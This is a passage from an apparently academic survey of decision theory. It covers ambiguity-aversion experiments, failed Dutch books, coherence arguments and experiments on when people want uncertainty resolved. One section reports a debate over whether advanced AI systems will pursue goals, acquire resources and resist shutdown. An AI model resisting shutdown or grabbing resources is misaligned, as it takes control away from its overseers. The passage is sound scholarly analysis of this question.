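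In earlier bets, 51 subjects had shown aversion to ambiguity. Of these, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. The difference was clearest among the 22 who had chosen the hedge, of whom 17 switched to red after the announcement and only four kept to their plan. About two thirds of the 66 subjects who were neutral towards ambiguity satisfied both principles, as expected-utility maximisers would.

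Nineteen of the ambiguity-averse subjects also satisfied both, but eighteen of them may not be counterexamples to the theory. They had bet on red both times at the start, so they had no reason to switch later. Those bets gave up one winning card in 200, worth five cents on average, and Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that the subjects were taking a short cut to avoid ambiguity. If we don't count such choices as evidence of dynamic consistency, only 17.6% of the ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied it. This is close to the 14.5% in a 2012 experiment by Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort, who asked subjects to imagine the announcement instead of making a real one.

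These results count against Machina's and McClennen's views as descriptions of how most ambiguity-averse people behave, but not as accounts of how they ought to behave. The test of consequentialism assumes that subjects saw the two bags as equivalent, even though different people had filled them. A more important limitation is that subjects didn't know they would get a second choice, so we can't tell whether those who switched to red were myopic or whether they would have foreseen the switch and tried to prevent it.

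## What coherence arguments show when only behaviour is observed

The trader in the last section profited from an agent that violated independence. A *coherence argument* generalises from such cases to the claim that any agent whose choices lack expected-utility structure will accept some series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Whichever of the three they have, they would pay a little to swap it for the one they prefer, so a trader can keep charging them for swaps that return them to the option they started with.

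The claim doesn't hold for every agent, so an observer can't conclude that an agent nobody can exploit chooses like an expected-utility maximiser. *Induced Preferences, Dynamic Consistency and Dutch Books* (Kelsey and Milne, 1997) gives a counterexample, in which an agent maximises expected utility over a large set of outcomes that includes variables the observer can't see. The agent's ranking of what the observer can see typically lacks expected-utility form, yet no Dutch book works against it.

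### A Dutch book that fails

The earlier choice between a trip around the world and a driving licence illustrates why. The trip is worth $2,000 but needs $100 of paperwork in advance, and the licence is worth $1,850. You therefore prefer the trip if both are certain, but the licence if each has an even chance. Suppose the trader who exploited this pattern in the last section tries again.

- Before the draw, you have an even chance of the trip, worth $900. The trader offers you an even chance of the licence instead, for a fee of $10. That leaves you with $915, so you accept.
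- You win the draw. The trader now offers you the trip in place of the licence for $20. An observer expects you to accept, having seen that you value a sure trip at $50 more than a sure licence. You refuse, because you haven't done the paperwork and it is too late to start.

Foreseeing the second offer would not make you any easier to exploit. You would compare whole plans, paperwork included:

| Plan | Expected value |
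|---|---|
| Keep the chance of the trip and do the paperwork | ½ × $2,000 − $100 = $900 |
| Switch to the licence and stop there | ½ × $1,850 − $10 = $915 |
| Switch, do the paperwork anyway and buy back the trip | ½ × ($2,000 − $20) − $110 = $880 |

If there were time to do the paperwork after the draw, you would accept the second offer. But then an even chance of the trip would have been worth ½ × $1,900 = $950 from the start, and you would have refused the first offer. The trader makes money only if the paperwork is due before the draw when he makes his first offer and after it when he makes his second.

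The same reasoning applies to any agent of this kind. Each trade it accepts raises its expected utility over full outcomes. If the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, news may raise or lower that expectation but doesn't change it on average. The trades therefore can't leave the agent worse off in every state than if it had refused them all.

So an observer can't conclude from an agent's violation of independence that a trader could exploit it, or from a failure to exploit it that its visible choices satisfy independence. The observer can learn something by offering the trades, because a myopic agent pays twice, while you pay once and then refuse. But a resolute agent also refuses an option that it would take in a fresh choice, so this test can't show whether an agent refuses out of resolve or because of paperwork. To find out, the observer would have to move the draw to before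 any paperwork is due. Your violation of independence would then disappear, while the resolute agent's would remain.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Your paperwork affects how much the trip is worth to you, but other hidden decisions affect how likely an outcome is. Kelsey and Milne (1999), in *Induced Preferences, Nonadditive Beliefs, and Multiple Priors*, study an agent that follows Savage's postulates but can secretly influence the odds. To an outsider, its probabilities may seem *non-additive* (for instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite don't add up to 1).

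*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes a manager who can recommend a colleague's employee for promotion or advise against him, and so bring his chances to anything between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount. A bet that pays $100 if he is promoted is worth $75 to her, because she will recommend him. A bet that pays $100 if he isn't is also worth $75, because she will advise against him. An observer who doesn't know about her influence infers that she gives each event a probability of 3/4.

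Someone who had those beliefs would buy both bets at $70 each, paying $140 for a guaranteed $100. The manager won't buy both at that price. Once she has the first bet, the second would only raise her chance of getting $100 from 3/4 to 1, so she will pay no more than $25 for it. The observer wrongly adds two prices that she would pay together only if she could influence the promotion in opposite directions at once.

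Hidden influence can also produce violations of the sure-thing principle. The manager has complete control over whether her own employee gets promoted, and no influence over a third employee, whose chance is 1/2. Baccelli considers four bets on these two promotions:

| Bet | Both promoted | Only the third employee | Only her own employee | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $0 | $40 | $30 |
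| 2 | $0 | $50 | $40 | $30 |
| 3 | $50 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $50 | $10 | $100 |

With bet 1, she promotes her employee and has an even chance of $50 or $40. Bet 2 gives her at best an even chance of $50 or $30, so she prefers bet 1. With bet 4, she doesn't promote her employee and has an even chance of $50 or $100. Bet 3 gives her at best an even chance of nothing or $100, so she prefers bet 4. Yet bets 1 and 2 differ only if the third employee gets promoted, and bets 3 and 4 differ in the same way. Her choices violate P4* as well as P2, because each pair only swaps $50 and nothing between the same two events. The observer therefore can't even infer a single probability measure from her choices.

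Baccelli's model assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the manager in every state, that influencing events costs her nothing, and that she always chooses the best action for the bet she has. Under these assumptions, Savage's P4 still holds, so the size of the prize never affects which event she bets on. P4 can fail if influence is costly. Suppose that promoting her employee for certain costs her the equivalent of $20, and that raising the chance part of the way costs proportionally less. If a bet pays $100 for a win and nothing for a loss, she prefers to bet on her own employee, which is worth $80, than on the third one, which is worth $50. If it pays $50 for a win and $40 for a loss, promoting her employee costs more than the $10 it gains. The bet on her own employee is then worth $40 and the bet on the third is worth $45, so she switches. An observer who notices the switch at least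 has reason to suspect that the model is missing something.

The manager seems to like ambiguity. Baccelli shows that her choices are indistinguishable from those of an agent who has no influence, considers a set of probability measures and judges each bet by its highest expected utility across the set. Hill's investor used the lowest, and most people who face Ellsberg's urns also dislike ambiguity. To explain that dislike, Kelsey and Milne add a second person who can take a hidden action. A hostile second person would have this effect, since you should prefer Urn II for either colour if a rival fills Urn I after hearing which colour you have bet on. Kelsey and Milne prove that the agent may appear averse to uncertainty over some class of acts even if the second person will very probably help.

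A similar mechanism works when the probabilities are given. Milne and Kelsey (1994) found in *Induced Preferences and Decision-Making Under Risk and Uncertainty* that induced preferences can take the rank-dependent form. An agent that seems to distort stated probabilities may therefore be taking into account what it can do about them.

### When any behaviour maximises something

Kelsey and Milne's observer goes wrong by describing outcomes too narrowly, but describing them too broadly creates the opposite problem. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that if an outcome may be an entire history of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can give a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually did, and 0 to all others. The myopic agent that paid the trader 310 for a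 sum it already had then maximises expected utility, because it counts as wanting a history that contains exactly those two exchanges.

Shah concluded that an agent can count as an expected-utility maximiser without being *goal-directed*, which he uses informally to describe behaviour that aims at some result. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls this argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

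In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has wasted $150 if it cares only about which city it is in and how much money it has, but if it cares about whole histories, it may like round trips. No theorem establishes which of these the agent must care about.

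Ngo gives two reasons against requiring outcomes to be states of the world at a single moment. First, the requirement excludes reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. Records can be lost or falsified, so no single moment contains enough information to tell whether the author succeeded. Second, the requirement doesn't make the theory testable. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the journey, so the world is not in the same state as when she left. Every choice she makes is therefore between new outcomes, and no series of choices can be inconsistent.

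In practice we ignore such details. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, we say that you changed your mind, although the second time you also have a memory of having refused. Ngo argues that the axioms don't specify which details to ignore. He later wrote that he was no longer confident that his two definitions of an outcome were useful, but he stood by the broad argument.

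### How finely may we describe outcomes?

Expected utility theory rules out some behaviour only if we limit how finely we may describe outcomes. One practical limit, from the ski trip example, is that an outcome may include things somebody could check, such as the skis you bought, but not the lotteries you might have chosen.

The philosopher John Broome proposed another limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991), that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. In his example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks refusing to climb would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle. If cowardice is a good reason to mind staying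 at home, then "staying at home" and "staying at home after refusing to climb" are different outcomes, and the cycle disappears. If it isn't, the cycle remains and Maurice is irrational.

Broome's rule deals well with the traveller. Her round trip is a different outcome from staying put if she enjoys the ride, but not merely because the sun has moved. An observer can't apply the rule just by watching her, though, because somebody has to judge which differences justify a preference, and people with different values may judge differently.

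The two limits can also conflict when an agent cares about delay. For example, one Kreps–Porteus agent values a chance p of a prize at p if the uncertainty resolves early and at p² if it resolves late. To describe this agent as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, we would have to include in each outcome both the date on which it learns the result and the chance of winning it faced while it waited. Including the date alone is not enough, because p² is not a probability-weighted average of dated utilities.

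Broome's rule might allow that, because spending a year with an even chance of disaster may be worse than spending it with a small one. But the outcome would then include the lottery, so independence would rule out no choices. An observer who wants a testable theory therefore has to describe this agent as violating expected utility, even if its concern about waiting is reasonable.

### The dispute about AI agents

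People concerned about AI safety use coherence arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. In an influential version, which Ngo quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that violations of coherence lead to behaviour that is worse for the agent than some alternative, such as paying someone a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back. If a human could predict such a violation, strong enough optimisation should have removed it, so we should be unable to predict any particular violation in a sufficiently advanced system. Many authors also infer that these systems will pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being shut down.

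Kelsey and Milne's result limits what we can infer from this argument about observed behaviour. Suppose an advanced AI system has to prepare for a task before it knows which task it will get, and we see only its choices among lotteries over tasks. We could confidently predict that it will violate independence, even though there is nothing for further optimisation to remove. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that his argument concerns the outcomes the system itself cares about, but an observer would have to know those outcomes to use his prediction.

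In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputed the argument's first step. This is the common claim that theorems prove an agent will pursue a *dominated strategy* unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none of them proves it.

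| Theorem | What it proves | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected-utility representation | It says nothing about dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | Agents whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
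| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It says nothing about preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Money pumps connect the axioms to dominated strategies, but only with further assumptions about how the agent behaves. Thornley concentrates on completeness, an axiom that Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, you would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If the dollar doesn't give you a preference, you have a *preferential gap*, and your preferences are incomplete.

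A trader may try to exploit the gap by offering you the album for your egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. You have no preference against either exchange, so you might accept both and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley replies that you can avoid this by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down, so after giving up the egg you would refuse the egg minus a dollar.

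He also proves that this policy never forces you to act against your preferences, provided that your strict preferences are transitive and you know what offers are coming. The policy could do so only if you had turned down an option A, and it then ruled out B for being worse than A and left you with C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would be worse than A. You would have foreseen that everything ahead was worse than A, so you would not have turned A down.

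The policy works because the agent lets the past affect its present choices, as Machina's agent does. Gustafsson's strongest money pump for completeness assumes that this would be irrational. Thornley answers that the question is what an advanced AI system will do, and that such a system has an obvious reason to adopt a policy that protects it. His agent therefore avoids dominated strategies without maximising expected utility, even over full outcomes. Kelsey and Milne's agent does maximise expected utility over full outcomes.

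### The replies to Thornley

Some commenters objected mainly to the title. One compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. The commenter thought that the theorems Thornley lists are plainly relevant to coherence, that completeness is a reasonable assumption, and that few of the people he cites make the strong claim he attributes to them. Thornley answered that he was attacking only the weak claim that every agent without an expected-utility representation will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. He is right about that, since his own agent is a counterexample, and it matters little whether we call the remaining results coherence theorems.

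A more important objection is that decision theory concerns only what an agent does. Even if its internal preferences are incomplete, an agent that remembers its past choices and sticks to them will eventually look as if it has a complete ranking. Thornley accepts that this would happen after a wide enough variety of decisions, but says it might take a very long time or never happen. In the meantime, an observer can detect a gap in the agent's preferences by adding a dollar to one option, as long as the agent makes each choice without regard to its earlier ones.

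He also argues that coherence arguments need assumptions about what the agent cares about. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money, and we should expect a capable agent to stop. If it cares about sequences of trades, we have no reason to expect a change. An observer who assumes nothing about the objects of preference can't make a prediction. This seems to me the most useful exchange in the dispute, because it applies equally to Yudkowsky's argument and to the claim that only behaviour matters.

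Another commenter pointed out that Thornley's policy can require an absurd choice after uncertainty resolves. Suppose you turn down a sure $50 for an even chance of $200 or $10, and you get the $10. Someone then offers you $45 in exchange for it. Under the policy, you must refuse because $45 is worse than the $50 you turned down, but refusing would be absurd. Thornley accepted the objection and restricted the policy to cases in which "no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime".

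The amendment is sensible, but it makes the policy harder to observe. Taking the $45 before anyone knows the result breaks the policy, but taking it after hearing that you won only $10 doesn't. An observer who sees both choices but doesn't know when you heard the result can't tell whether you broke the policy.

### A weaker pressure towards coherence

Even if no theorem rules out incoherent agents, they may still tend to become more coherent. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an outsider could invent a utility function to fit its behaviour. If the traveller cares only about her location and her money, she has a reason to change, even if someone else might have enjoyed the same expensive round trip. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the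 behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, but holds that some pressure towards coherence remains.

This is a good answer to Shah, since rationalising a mistake doesn't make it any less harmful. But an observer who knows only that an agent is under pressure to be coherent can't infer its eventual utility function. The traveller could break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each reversal would give her a different ranking of the cities. She could also keep all three and adopt a policy of never completing a circle.

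Knowing how an AI system was trained may supply some of the missing information. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system according to its results. A system that spent resources going round in circles would usually score badly, so training should discourage it from valuing that for its own sake. This is a reason to expect goals that concern results, and Shah's argument doesn't count against it. But this reason depends on knowing about the training, so someone who sees only the finished system's choices doesn't have it.

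### Inferring goals from behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) examine how much behaviour can reveal about an agent that may make mistakes. They divide an agent into a goal and a *planner*, which turns the goal into actions. Any behaviour is compatible with many such pairs. An agent that always chooses tea over coffee may want tea and plan well, or want coffee and plan so badly that it always chooses tea. It may also have no goal and a planner that always outputs "tea". Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. An observer therefore needs assumptions about the planner that can't be inferred from the behaviour.

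Researchers have begun to test language models for expected-utility structure. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to choose between two described outcomes and fitted a utility function to their answers. In larger models, the utilities fitted to lotteries came closer to the expected utilities of the lotteries' outcomes. This is evidence of expected-utility structure in the answers, but a model that must pick one of two options can't report a preferential gap. The answers may also depend on the format of the questions, as Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found for surveys of cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation*. Mazeika and colleagues varied when a model would receive money, to measure its patience, but neither study varied when uncertainty would resolve. To look for induced preferences, researchers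 could offer a model the same lotteries twice, announcing the result before it has to commit to a plan in one case and afterwards in the other.

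## Experiments on the timing of resolution

For decades, experimenters have offered people the same lottery with early or late news. When the outcomes are good, most subjects choose early news. Early news about money also helps them plan, so this choice doesn't show that they care about timing itself. According to *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024), the evidence is still inconclusive on whether people prefer early or late resolution, and the answer may depend heavily on context. For example, people may prefer not to hear early when the outcome could be very bad.

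### How much would a finance model pay?

Epstein and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in 2014. Your consumption for the rest of your life is uncertain, and you will learn it only as it happens. What fraction of it, now and in every later month, would you give up to learn everything next month, if you couldn't use the information? This fraction is the timing premium. They calculated it for a widely used asset-pricing model by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, in which changes in consumption growth can last for years. With an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1.5, the premium is 23 or 24% if relative risk aversion is 7.5, and 29 or 31% if it is 10. The higher figure in each pair is for the version of the model in which volatility changes over time.

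When the elasticity is 1 and volatility is constant, the premium has a simple formula:

premium = 1 − exp[−½(R − 1) × σ²β²/(1 − β²) × (1 + K)]

R is relative risk aversion, σ is the size of monthly shocks to consumption, and β is the weight on the future. K is larger when changes in expected growth are bigger or last longer. With Bansal and Yaron's values (β = 0.998, σ = 0.0078), K is about 3.7, and an R of 10 gives a premium of 27%. If expected growth never changed, K would be zero and the premium would be less than 7%. Most of the premium therefore comes from the assumption that good and bad times last. In a model of rare economic disasters, Epstein and colleagues found a premium of 42% when the risk of disaster is persistent and 22% when it isn't.

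Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) thought it implausible that people would give up a quarter of their consumption for information they couldn't use. They based this judgement on introspection, because the experiments they knew of had tested whether people prefer early news but had not measured how strongly they prefer it.

### Paying for early news with YouTube time

Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, measured the premium directly. To rule out planning, they offered 61 students in Berlin time on YouTube instead of money, and the students had to use that time in the laboratory.

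The students came three times, with a gap of one week and then a gap of four. The second and third sessions each lasted 90 minutes, or 180 half-minute units, which students divided between watching YouTube and a dull task of moving sliders on a screen. They had no say in the division on the day. At the third session, a coin toss gave them either 170 units of YouTube or 10. Before that, they chose between two arrangements:

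- They toss the coin at the first session, and get 100 units of YouTube at the second.
- They toss the coin five weeks later, at the start of the third session, and get some other amount of YouTube at the second, between 30 and 170 units.

A student who is indifferent when the late toss comes with 110 units is willing to give up 10 units for early news, or 5.3% of the 190 units that the early arrangement provides on average. Students also received €5 per session and €35 for finishing their work, whatever they chose. They made 56 choices in all, and one, drawn at random, counted.

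The average premium was 4.5%, but the median was zero.

| Timing premium | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | 59% |
| 2 to 10% | 26% |
| Above 10% | 15% |

Two students would have given up more than a third of their YouTube time for an early toss, and nobody strongly preferred a late one. In the published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), Kubler and colleagues report that subjects would have given up about 5% of their time on average and that roughly 40% were indifferent to timing.

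This design removes nearly all the planning value of early news. Students could visit only YouTube, because with the whole internet available they might have saved online errands for the session. Meissner and Pfeiffer accept that knowing in advance how long they would be watching may still have been slightly useful to students, so they treat their figures as upper limits on the preference for early news.

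The 30% is for a lifetime of persistent risk, whereas the students faced one coin toss about one afternoon, so the gap between the 30% and the measured 5% doesn't show that the finance model is wrong. For the students' toss, Epstein and Zin's formula, with an elasticity of 1.5 and equal weight on both sessions, predicts a premium of about 6% for a risk aversion of 7.5 and about 4% for a risk aversion of 10. The measured average is therefore what we would expect from the finance parameters.

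The individual results are much worse for the theory. Meissner and Pfeiffer used the students' other choices to estimate their attitudes to risk and to uneven consumption, which determine the timing premium in Epstein and Zin's formula. For the group as a whole, relative risk aversion and the reciprocal of the elasticity were both about 0.29. When these are equal, the formula predicts that nobody will pay for early news, but a sizeable minority did. The formula also failed to predict which students would pay. The 2017 draft reports no significant relation between predicted and measured premiums, and the published version reports a negative correlation. Errors in estimating each student's attitudes could hide a positive relation, but they wouldn't normally turn it into a negative one. We therefore can't infer people's attitudes to timing from their attitudes to risk and uneven consumption.

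An earlier experiment, Brown and Kim's *Do Individuals Have Preferences Used in Macro-Finance Models?*, seemed to support the theory. Most subjects preferred early resolution and had a relative risk aversion above the reciprocal of their elasticity, as the formula requires. Meissner and Pfeiffer object that experiments with money can't separate this preference from the wish to plan. The preference may also be weak. Zarate-Pina (2021), in *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity*, offered 121 students in London a chance to win £15 and let them hear the result either at once or 30 minutes later. Everyone had to stay for the full half hour either way. Depending on the lottery, about 70 to 85% chose early news. But only 11 to 27% kept to their choice, whether early or late, when the prize for switching was £15.50.

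Timing seems to matter more in a market experiment. Duffy, Jiang and Xie (2021), in *Pricing Indefinitely Lived Assets*, had subjects trade assets that might go on paying dividends indefinitely. The assets sold for about 40% of what they would be worth to a risk-neutral trader. Neither uncertainty about the total dividends nor uncertainty about how long trading would last could explain the low prices, but the timing of resolution played a crucial role. Epstein and Zin's preferences, combined with distorted probabilities, could account for the prices.

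### Waiting for the draw and waiting for the money

People become more willing to take risks when both the draw and the payment of a lottery are delayed. In a 2006 experiment by Charles Noussair and Ping Wu, subjects chose between a safer lottery paying $10 or $8 and a riskier one paying $19.50 or $0.50. The chance of the larger prize was the same in both lotteries and rose by ten percentage points from one choice to the next. When the draw and payment were three months away, most subjects either chose as they did without the delay or switched to the riskier lottery at a lower chance of the larger prize.

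People may tolerate more risk when money is delayed because their utility for it is less curved. In *Risk Preferences at Different Time Periods* (2011), Abdellaoui, Diecidue and Öncüler tested this with two-prize money lotteries. They compared only lotteries with the same delay, so that impatience couldn't affect the choice, and estimated subjects' utility curves and the weights they gave to probabilities. Delay again made subjects more tolerant of risk. Their probability weights became more optimistic, but their utility curves did not change significantly.

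We can't tell from these experiments whether the timing of the news matters, because they delay the payment together with the draw. A subject whose lottery is three months away waits three months for both the result and the prize, and either delay could affect how they feel about the risk. To isolate the effect of the news, an experimenter has to fix the date of payment and move only the draw.

Abdellaoui, Diecidue and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Risk*, did this in two experiments. Their lotteries again had two outcomes and paid on a fixed future date, but the draw took place either immediately or later. With the late draw, subjects became more pessimistic about their chances of winning, the opposite of the 2011 result, and less sensitive to differences between probabilities.

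The two results are compatible if a distant payment makes people bolder, a distant draw makes them more cautious, and the payment has the larger effect when both are distant. *Risking the Future?* (2021) supports this explanation. Its experiment controlled for the timing of the draw and for impatience, and people still took more risks when the consequences were delayed. Most of the change was again in how they weighted probabilities.

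### Is the attitude to timing in the utilities or the weights?

Abdellaoui and colleagues asked which part of a person's preferences changes when the draw is delayed. In Kreps and Porteus's theory, an attitude to timing comes from the function W, which turns next year's expected utility into today's value. Alternatively, people may weight probabilities differently when they have to wait for the result.

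They measured attitudes to timing with *matching probabilities*. If you are indifferent between a late 50% chance of a prize and an early 25% chance, the matching probability is 25%. For a Kreps–Porteus agent, matching probabilities measure W directly. If W leaves the utilities of winning (1) and losing (0) unchanged, the matching probability for a late chance p is W(p). The agent with W(v) = v² would match a late 50% with an early 25%.

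We can't tell from one such answer whether W or the weights are responsible, because an agent with no W would give the same answer if it gave a late 50% chance the same weight as an early 25% chance. But the two explanations make different predictions if the loser gets a consolation prize with a utility of 0.5.

| | Loser gets nothing | Loser gets a consolation prize |
|---|---|---|
| W(v) = v² | 25% | 42% |
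| Different weights for late draws | 25% | 25% |

With the consolation prize, the late even chance has an expected utility of 0.75, which is worth 0.75² = 0.5625 to the Kreps–Porteus agent. An early chance q is worth 0.25 + 0.75q, so the two are equal when q is about 42%. If timing affects only the weights, the q that makes them equal does not depend on the prizes.

In *Temporal Risk*, Abdellaoui and colleagues fitted a general model that allowed the timing of resolution to affect both utility and probability weighting. The explanation based on probability weighting fitted and predicted the choices better than the one based on utility. This suggests that Kreps and Porteus were right that timing matters but wrong to attribute its effect to utility.

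Because these lotteries paid out on a fixed date, learning the result early could still have helped subjects plan. The disadvantage of learning it late would then look like pessimism about late draws. But planning couldn't explain why subjects would value a small chance of winning more when the draw was late than when it was early, as they might if a late draw made them much less sensitive to probabilities.

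### All at once or in stages

Many people also care whether uncertainty resolves all at once or in stages. Epper and Fehr-Duda note in their review of the evidence that people who evaluate a lottery stage by stage may become less willing to take risks. Under Dillenberger's theory, people who choose as Allais predicted should dislike getting news in stages, but recent experiments have often found the opposite.

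Lee, Ngangoue and Schotter (2024), in *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains*, showed 200 subjects three cards with different prizes, such as 40, 60 and 80 credits, at eight credits to the dollar. The computer removed two cards at random and paid the prize on the last one. Subjects chose whether to have both cards removed at once, or one card first and the other 15 seconds later. In a second version, the numbers on the cards were percentage chances of winning 100 credits. Each subject made 16 choices in each version.

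| | Cards show money | Cards show chances |
|---|---|---|
| One card at a time | 76.2% | 44.3% |
| Both at once | 19.1% | 48.7% |
| Don't care | 4.7% | 7.0% |

Planning can't explain why people chose stages, since there is nothing to plan in 15 seconds. Indifference isn't a good explanation either. When Lee and colleagues asked another 51 subjects how much they would need to be paid to switch, the average was 5.1 credits (64 cents) for money and 3.2 credits (40 cents) for chances.

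The difference between the two versions is a problem for Kreps and Porteus's model. Their agent prefers stages if W is concave and a single announcement if W is convex, whether the cards show money or chances. But 43% of the subjects usually chose stages for money and a single announcement for chances, so no W that is concave throughout or convex throughout fits their choices.

Lee and colleagues think people choose stages in the hope of reaching a better lottery. If the 40 card is removed first, you have an even chance of 60 or 80, which may seem much more attractive than the original three cards. To test whether earlier news mattered, they started some subjects with four cards and removed one at random before asking them to choose. When the cards showed money, 86% of those who expressed a preference chose stages after losing the lowest card, but only 42% did after losing the highest, which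 left them less to hope for.

People are less keen on learning the outcome in stages when they stand to lose. Lee and colleagues gave 82 other subjects 100 credits and used cards that took credits away. The share choosing stages fell by about 21 percentage points, although stages remained the most popular choice for money. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann in which the bad outcome was an electric shock, and subjects preferred to learn everything at once.

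Even the description of the draw can affect when people want to learn the result. Kirby Nielsen found in 2020 that people wanted to know sooner if the draw had already taken place and the experimenter was only revealing the result, but preferred to wait if the draw was still to come. A theory based only on when each piece of news arrives would predict the same preference in both cases.

### Stages when the odds are unknown

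Zarate-Pina compared resolving lotteries in stages with resolving them in a single announcement, under both risk and ambiguity. Each lottery depended on the number on a ball. In the staged version, subjects first learned whether the number was above or below a threshold, and half an hour later whether they had won. For example, the first announcement might change a 50% chance of winning to 75% or to about 44%.

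Sixty of the students knew the odds. They were fairly evenly split between learning the result in stages and hearing it in a single announcement, and their chance of winning made little difference. The paper's abstract describes a majority strictly against stages, which is stronger than its discussion supports. For the other 61 students, half of the 200 balls had unknown numbers. Roughly two thirds of these students preferred stages to early news when about 10% of the numbers won, but only about a fifth did when about 90% won.

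The best-known theory of ambiguity aversion predicts that nobody in this group should want to learn the result in stages. Like Hill's investor, an agent in this theory judges each bet by the worst probability it considers possible. Suppose the winning numbers are 1 to 5 and 96 to 100, and the threshold is 37. Of the 100 known balls, 10 win, so if all the unknown balls lose, the chance of winning is 10/200, or 5%. If the agent hears that the number is 37 or below, the worst case is that all the unknown balls are in this range and lose, which leaves 5 winners among 137 balls, a chance of 3.6%. If it hears that the number is above 37, the worst case is 5 winners among 163 balls, or 3.1%. The agent will feel worse off whichever it hears, so it should avoid the partial news.

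Only 3 of the 61 students made choices that fitted this theory, while the choices of another 5 and 4 fitted two rival theories. The students' dislike of ambiguity in a version of Ellsberg's urns was not significantly related to whether they liked news in stages. These results may not carry over to other designs. Lee and colleagues report that subjects in a 2022 experiment by Brown and others generally preferred early news to both late news and news in stages, and that those who wanted early news under risk tended to want it under ambiguity too.

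### Inferring utility from delayed choices

If delay changes how people weight probabilities, an observer who assumes expected utility will attribute the resulting change in their choices to their utility functions. Suppose someone's utility for money is always the square root of the amount, and we want to find the sure sum, paid on the same date as the prize, that they would value as much as an even chance of $100. The weights below are invented, but they change in the directions that the experiments found.

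| Draw | Payment | Weight on winning | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Today | 0.45 | $20.25 |
| Today | In a year | 0.55 | $30.25 |
| In a year | In a year | 0.50 | $25.00 |

This person's utility curve is the same in all three rows, but an observer who sets u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1 will assign a utility of 1/2 to each of these three sums and conclude that the curve depends on the dates. The delayed payment makes the person bolder, but someone who compared only the first and last rows would attribute this to waiting for the draw.

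Knowing the dates is not enough to correct the error, because people differ so much in how they value early news. When there is nothing to plan, the date of the news can be ignored for a student who didn't care when the coin was tossed, but not for one who would give up a third of their YouTube time to hear early. Given the negative correlation in Meissner and Pfeiffer's results, we could not have distinguished these two students by measuring their attitudes to risk and uneven consumption.

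## Which choice data would identify the utility function

Most records of choice come from markets, where an observer sees prices, budgets and purchases. The stakes are real and the records can be long, so such data might seem more informative than a few dozen answers in a laboratory. *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* (Echenique, 2019) surveys what market data can show.

### Testing a list of purchases

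Suppose our football fan can buy two kinds of ticket before a match. A home ticket pays $1 if the home team wins, and an away-or-draw ticket pays $1 if it doesn't. We record two purchases, and she learns nothing about the match in between.

| Purchase | Price of home ticket | Price of other ticket | Home tickets bought | Other tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60¢ | 40¢ | 30 | 20 |
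| Second | 60¢ | 50¢ | 100 | 120 |

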